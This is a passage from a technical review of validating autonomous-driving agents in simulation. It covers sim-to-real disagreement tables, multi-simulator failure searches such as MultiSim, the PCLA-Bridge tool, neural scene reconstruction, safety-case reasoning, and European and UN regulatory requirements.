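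The researchers added two setups that were part simulated and part real. In one, the real car moved through the room but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the system received real sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted. The table shows how many runs failed.

| Driving system and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
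|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, different room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, different room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The simulated and real results agreed only in tests that neither car failed. The simulated car failed five times, all in one test that the real car always passed, and the real car failed seven times, all in tests that the simulated car always passed.

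The camera network had been trained on real images, so its false alarms on the hard course probably came from the unfamiliar simulated ones. CARLA agents are usually trained on simulated images, so false confidence is the greater worry for them. The camera network's results in the different room gave false confidence, because the real background interfered with the network but the simulated one apparently didn't.

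To find the cause of the modular system's real-world failures, the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions. Both the real and the simulated car then completed the hard course in all eight runs, so the failures came from the obstacle detection rather than the planner or the car's movements. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied cleaner sensor data.

Mixed reality reproduced the number of real failures in every test, but it requires a physical car and a room with motion-tracking cameras. The experiment had few runs and used a car much smaller than a road vehicle. The researchers expect full-size cars and industrial simulators to have similar problems, though not necessarily to the same degree. Full-size vehicles appear in 76 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, most often in work on vehicle dynamics.

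That review calls for public sets of paired simulated and physical runs. These should report how often a pass in simulation becomes a failure in the physical run, and how often the reverse happens, because an overall agreement rate can hide false confidence. For example, if 95 of 100 tests pass in both settings and five pass only in simulation, the agreement rate is 95% even though the simulator missed all five physical failures.

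### When simulators disagree

Running the same test in two simulators is cheaper than using a real car. In the SimFusion experiments with Autoware Mini, 18% of the scenarios that passed in the simpler simulator failed in CARLA, and 29% of those that passed in CARLA failed in the simpler one. Sorokin and colleagues found that the simulators agreed mainly on scenarios without a failure, so agreement was weakest in the unsafe scenarios.

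Researchers have also compared simulators of similar complexity. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes running the same tests in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) give an example in which the same steering network drove a 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. It kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in Donkey or BeamNG.

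To find failures that don't depend on one simulator, they developed a search called MultiSim:

1. The search generates a road from a list of segment lengths and angles.
2. The same network drives along this road in two simulators.
3. The search favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre by similar amounts in both simulators. It also favours roads that differ from earlier ones.
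4. The researchers rerun a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator.

A failure counts as confirmed only if the car leaves the lane in all five reruns. The researchers tested three steering networks and compared MultiSim with two alternatives. One searched in a single simulator. The other, digital siblings, searched in two simulators separately and then exchanged test cases between them. The average share of failures confirmed was 47% for a single simulator, 65% for digital siblings and 70% for MultiSim.

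Part of this gain comes from how the researchers confirmed failures. A failure from a single simulator had to recur in two others, whereas a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and only had to recur in the third. MultiSim also didn't always find more confirmed failures. For the DAVE-2 network, searching in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators, BeamNG and Donkey. But 99% of the failures found with that pair recurred in the third simulator, so engineers would waste little time on false alarms. For the TCP network, only 25% of the failures found with the same pair recurred, so testers can't assume that a pair that works well for one agent will work well for another.

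Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that they match reality, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in the 2026 review. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share the same errors. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), the original work on digital siblings, found that two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, but it tested those predictions against a more detailed simulation of a small car rather than the physical car.

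### PCLA-Bridge: CARLA agents in other simulators

Until recently, researchers had to rewrite parts of a CARLA agent to run it elsewhere. *PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a tool that runs an unmodified agent without a CARLA server. The tool converts outside sensor data into the format the agent expects, supplies a route and a simulated clock, and returns the agent's steering, throttle and brake values. If a sensor is missing, the tool sends the agent zeros in place of its data. Privileged agents such as PlanT 2.0 can't use the tool because they need true object positions from CARLA.

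The researchers tested eight agents in two scenes in each of three simulators. MetaDrive has simple graphics, while AWSIM is a photorealistic simulator for Autoware. AlpaSim shows reconstructions of real drives but provides no lidar. The table shows how many metres of the route each agent covered in each scene, with the harder scene second.

| Agent | Sensors | MetaDrive | AWSIM | AlpaSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
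| TransFuser v4 (lav) | Camera and lidar | 195 / 197 | 40 / 39 | 80 / 40 |
| TransFuser v4 (aim) | Camera | 123 / 43 | 22 / 30 | 80 / 39 |
| ThinkTwice | Camera and lidar | 122 / 156 | 30 / 107 | 66 / 72 |
| InterFuser | Camera and lidar | 122 / 28 | 7 / 86 | 40 / 39 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 116 / 117 | 163 / 24 | 13 / 42 |
| SimLingo | Camera | 130 / 73 | 0 / 11 | 80 / 39 |
| LBC | Camera | 85 / 85 | 18 / 0 | 39 / 40 |
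| NEAT | Camera | 42 / 18 | 0 / 9 | 26 / 38 |

All eight agents ran in all three simulators, which was the main aim of the study. How well they drove depended heavily on the scene. SimLingo covered at most 11 metres in AWSIM but 80 metres in one AlpaSim scene, even though AlpaSim's images come from real streets. The lack of lidar in AlpaSim doesn't explain the short distances there, because the agents that normally use lidar covered 49 metres on average and the camera-only agents covered 48.

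These figures aren't safety results. The study reports neither route lengths nor collision counts, and it has no matching CARLA scenes for comparison. The researchers attribute the differences to how well each agent transfers, since all eight did well on the Leaderboard. But connecting the agents to the new simulator can also cause errors. AlpaSim takes a planned path as input, so the researchers had to convert each agent's steering and pedal commands into one. They also had to correct a sign error in the car's position data.

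The researchers also replayed real recordings from the nuScenes dataset to a CARLA-trained agent. The agent steered left where the road turned left, but it hardly pressed the throttle, which they interpret as excessive caution.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco had a similar problem when they ran TCP outside CARLA. The pre-trained agent failed consistently in their three simulators, and they had to retrain it on data from all three before they could use it. In the PCLA-Bridge work, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues have not yet run a comparable test of these agents on a physical vehicle, but they plan to.

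### Reconstructed scenes and generated video

AlpaSim's images come from Gaussian splatting, a form of neural reconstruction that represents a recorded street as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded camera images, and can then render the street from nearby positions. This preserves details that an artist might leave out, such as worn lane markings and cluttered shopfronts. According to *Ego2Flow* (2026), the Cam2Sim method combines Gaussian splatting with CARLA scenes, so CARLA can still move the vehicles.

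The reconstruction is least reliable where the recording has little information. If the recording car never captured the far side of a parked van, the program has to infer what is there. An agent that swerves around the van may then receive a blurred or distorted view of the street at the moment that decides the test. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that materials, reflections and objects that change shape remain difficult even with Gaussian splatting.

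Generative models can instead restyle CARLA's images or produce new video. They can add realistic rain or lighting without anyone recording it, but they may change what is in the scene. If the model paints over a pedestrian, the agent can't see the pedestrian and doesn't brake, but CARLA still records a collision. If the model adds a pedestrian and the agent brakes, CARLA records unnecessary braking. Testers therefore need to check that the generated images still match CARLA's record of the scene.

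Lambertenghi and colleagues note in the 2025 study that such methods produce visible errors, take more computing time and don't correct the vehicle's movements. Better images, for example, would not have stopped the simulated car from turning left too sharply. The engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* judge a simulator by its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing a camera network.

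### Simulation and proof in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the overall claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Suppose a developer wants to show that a car fails in fewer than 3% of encounters with pedestrians in its ODD. The argument could have three steps:

1. The agent passes 299 randomly drawn encounters in simulation. With 95% confidence, its simulated failure rate is below 1%.
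2. The developer randomly chooses 149 encounters that the agent passes in simulation and repeats them on a test track. The car passes them all. With 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of simulated passes turn into real failures.
3. Every real failure either also fails in simulation or is one of these false passes. The real failure rate is therefore below 1% + 2% = 3%.

Each of the first two steps has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the conclusion is at least 90%. More simulation can't bring the limit on the failure rate below 2%, because that 2% depends on the track tests. A 3% failure rate would be far too high for a real car. Lowering the limit on false passes to 0.1% would take 2,995 track runs without a failure.

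Paired runs can also correct a simulated measurement. Suppose the real car stays an average of 1.9 metres from pedestrians in 100 track runs. In simulation, the average is 2.1 metres for the same 100 encounters but 2.0 metres for 10,000 encounters. The 100 encounters were therefore slightly easier than average, and the corrected estimate for the real car is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8 metres. Sim2Val, one of the methods in the 2026 review, uses this technique, known as control variates. The technique helps only if encounters that are harder in simulation also tend to be harder in reality.

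A proof needs the same kind of supporting evidence. To use a certificate for blended images in a safety case, the developer would also have to show that real fog resembles the blends and that the steering limit keeps the car in its lane. The racing-car proofs lacked this evidence because their lidar model left out reflective surfaces.

Several standards guide this work. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 calls for a full safety case but sets no pass mark for the vehicle's driving. A Bench2Drive score could be part of the evidence in such a case, but the developer would have to explain why 220 deliberately difficult routes represent the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in.

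### What European and UN rules ask for

*Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (DGITM, French transport ministry, 2024) summarises the approach to scenarios in EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation contains a minimum set of about ten common traffic situations. Manufacturers must add others, using a method that covers reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including technical failures. They draw these from accident data, driving experience and risk analysis, and continue to collect new ones once the vehicles are in use.

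The regulation requires a safe response but does not set pass-fail criteria for each scenario. DGITM stresses that passing a fixed list of scenarios doesn't prove that a vehicle is safe, because the manufacturer must still consider every reasonably foreseeable situation. A good result on a public CARLA benchmark would therefore cover only part of what the manufacturer has to show.

DGITM also suggests that manufacturers identify the most severe scenarios in each family, assuming that a vehicle that handles those will handle the milder ones too. InterFuser's merging tests contradicted that assumption, so testers also need to sample the milder scenarios.

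A 2024 UN document on future rules for automated driving combines simulation with safety audits, track tests and driving on real roads. It calls for scenario parameters to be chosen at random, which makes it harder to tune an agent to a known test. Manufacturers would also have to show that their vehicles pose no more risk than conventional ones.

Separate UN guidelines address how to assess the simulation software. According to the 2026 review, researchers still need to turn such requirements into measurable limits, such as how far a simulated braking distance may differ from a real one before the test no longer counts. The limit would depend on the claim being tested. A half-metre error may not matter in a test of whether the car stops for a red light at all, but it could change the result when a pedestrian is 40 centimetres beyond the car's stopping point.
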